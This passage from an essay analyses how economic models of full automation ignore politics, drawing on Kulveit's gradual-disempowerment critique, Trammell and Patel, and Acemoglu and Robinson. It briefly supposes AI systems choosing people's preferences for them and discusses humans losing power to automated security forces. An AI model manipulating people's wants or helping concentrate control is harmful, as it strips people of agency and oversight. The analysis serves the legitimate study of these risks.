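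Standard models also take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares adults dealing with much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old, whose parents can usually change what the child wants. In a standard model, people could therefore count as getting what they want even if AI systems had chosen those wants for them.

### Secure ownership under full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) let machines replace people completely but assume that ownership stays secure. They begin with Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated capital, which limited inequality. This correction disappears once machines can operate without workers.

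Almost everything would then end up with the people who started out richest, saved the most and invested for the long run, or with their heirs. The richest 1% of Americans already own 54% of the public company shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital, or something close to it, could prevent extreme inequality.

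Kulveit calls Trammell and Patel's essay an example of economics with hidden assumptions, and guesses that those assumptions have at most about a 1% chance of holding. The criticism is partly unfair, because Trammell and Patel do discuss robotic armies and whether democracy could last. They argue that people can have power because production needs them or because they could do a lot of damage. In their view, a society with enough imagination could preserve some of the power that comes from the ability to do damage, and spread it widely. They compare this to people going to the gym once their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

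A commenter who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* found this unconvincing. Engineered viruses, one of Trammell and Patel's examples, would endanger people much more than they would endanger a state that ran on machines. If people could do serious damage, rulers would also have a reason to want fewer of them or to control them more tightly. This is a strong objection to relying on people's capacity for violence, although other sources of influence, such as law and widespread ownership, may be less dangerous.

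Ownership may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting far ahead. In a rapidly changing economy, new wealth tends to go to those who first identify profitable investments, and AI systems could do that before people do. But many aristocratic families remained rich for generations, so their example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they become poor.

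Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about redistribution than about equality. They think that as long as democracy lasts, governments could tax more heavily under full automation because they would no longer have to reward hard work. But investors could also move their capital abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year. The low-tax country might soon grow too powerful for others to punish.

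### Reasons to hold politics fixed

Economists have a good reason to leave all this out of a model. If wages, ownership and government all changed together, nobody could tell which change had produced the result. Restrepo writes that he chose a competitive economy because it "highlights the key economic forces at play". His model can show how abundant compute affects wages when markets work well. The assumption becomes a problem only when readers treat that result as a forecast of how people will live. Trammell and Patel similarly say they want to explore what follows from Piketty's model, rather than combine it with every other consequence of AGI.

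People could live on shares, a public fund or government payments instead of wages. A government that can cancel a monthly payment has more power over its citizens than one that would have to confiscate their shares, though people need the state's protection in either case.

Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working. In many democracies they vote at higher rates than young adults, and politicians hesitate to cut their pensions. This influence does not depend on anyone needing their labor. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and human officials and soldiers still run the state that pays them. Their influence might not survive if nobody's labor were needed.

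### Economists who study power

Economists already have theories of why rulers share power. In a 2000 article, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that Western elites extended the right to vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution. A threatened elite can promise to share its wealth, but people know it may break the promise once the danger passes. Giving people the vote makes the promise more credible, because they can continue to tax the rich after that.

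The same reasoning works in an economy that needs no labor. Suppose a small elite owns all the machines, which produce 100 units a year, and everybody else earns nothing. A revolution would permanently cut output by 40% and leave the rebels with 60 units a year. If people can organize a revolt in only one year out of four, the elite has no reason to share anything in the other three. Even if it gave away all 100 units whenever a revolt was possible, people would average only 25 a year, so patient citizens would prefer to revolt. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote.

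If people can revolt in three years out of four, the elite can prevent a revolt without sharing power by paying them a little over 80 units in each of those years, which averages just over 60 a year overall. Acemoglu and Robinson used this logic to help explain why Germany, where socialists were permanently well organized, developed a welfare state before it became a full democracy. Oman's spending on schools and health fits the same logic.

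In the example, people whose work is worth nothing still receive more than half of output, or the power to demand it, because they could revolt. If automated police could stop every revolt before it began, the elite would have no reason to share money or power. But the theory doesn't explain every extension of the vote, and rulers may have motives besides fear.

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined redistribution in their chapter of the 2019 NBER volume on AI. Labor-saving machines can make everybody better off if a government can compensate people at no cost, but workers have good reason to oppose the machines if compensation is too expensive or politically impossible. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested taxing windfall gains and shortening patents so that more of the benefit would reach the public. As Kulveit and colleagues note, they also considered a future in which people can't afford necessities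 and may be too weak to defend their property. So economists had raised the question of power by 2019, but few built models around it.

Acemoglu still takes the risk of revolt seriously. In Lichtenberg's (2026) interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, he warned about what might happen if 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find jobs, and said there had been revolutions wherever this had happened before. That is too strong, since more than half of the young people in the Greek and Spanish labor forces were unemployed in 2013 and both countries remained democracies. Acemoglu added that revolutions are unpredictable and depend on repression, redistribution and the attitudes of a generation.

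Acemoglu has co-written leading models of automation and, separately, of political power. He has little reason to combine them to study full automation, because he doubts that AGI is close and expects AI to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. Economists who do expect AGI have mostly used models of growth and wages, which don't include a government that might stop responding to its citizens.

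### What full automation would add to a model

Economists can model full automation without modeling political power. Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's both let machines do every task, but neither includes anyone who could seize property. If the labor share tends to zero, almost all income eventually comes from sources other than work, and who receives it depends on ownership and politics.

Full automation would remove the leverage workers have from being able to strike. In the simple economy with 100 workers, a general strike would stop most output at the start but almost none thirty years later. Employers would then have little reason to make concessions. Economists could add this loss of leverage to Acemoglu and Robinson's framework and let the chance of a successful revolt fall as automated policing became cheaper. They could also allow AI systems to own capital. None of this would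 require new mathematics, but economists would have to defend assumptions about politics for which they have little data.

People could also lose power long before their work lost its value. A government might automate its police and army while nurses and electricians were still scarce and well paid. These workers could strike, but they would have no sympathetic soldiers to rely on if the government used force against them. So even economists who think AGI is far away, or that some human work will always be valuable, have reason to study who would control automated security forces.
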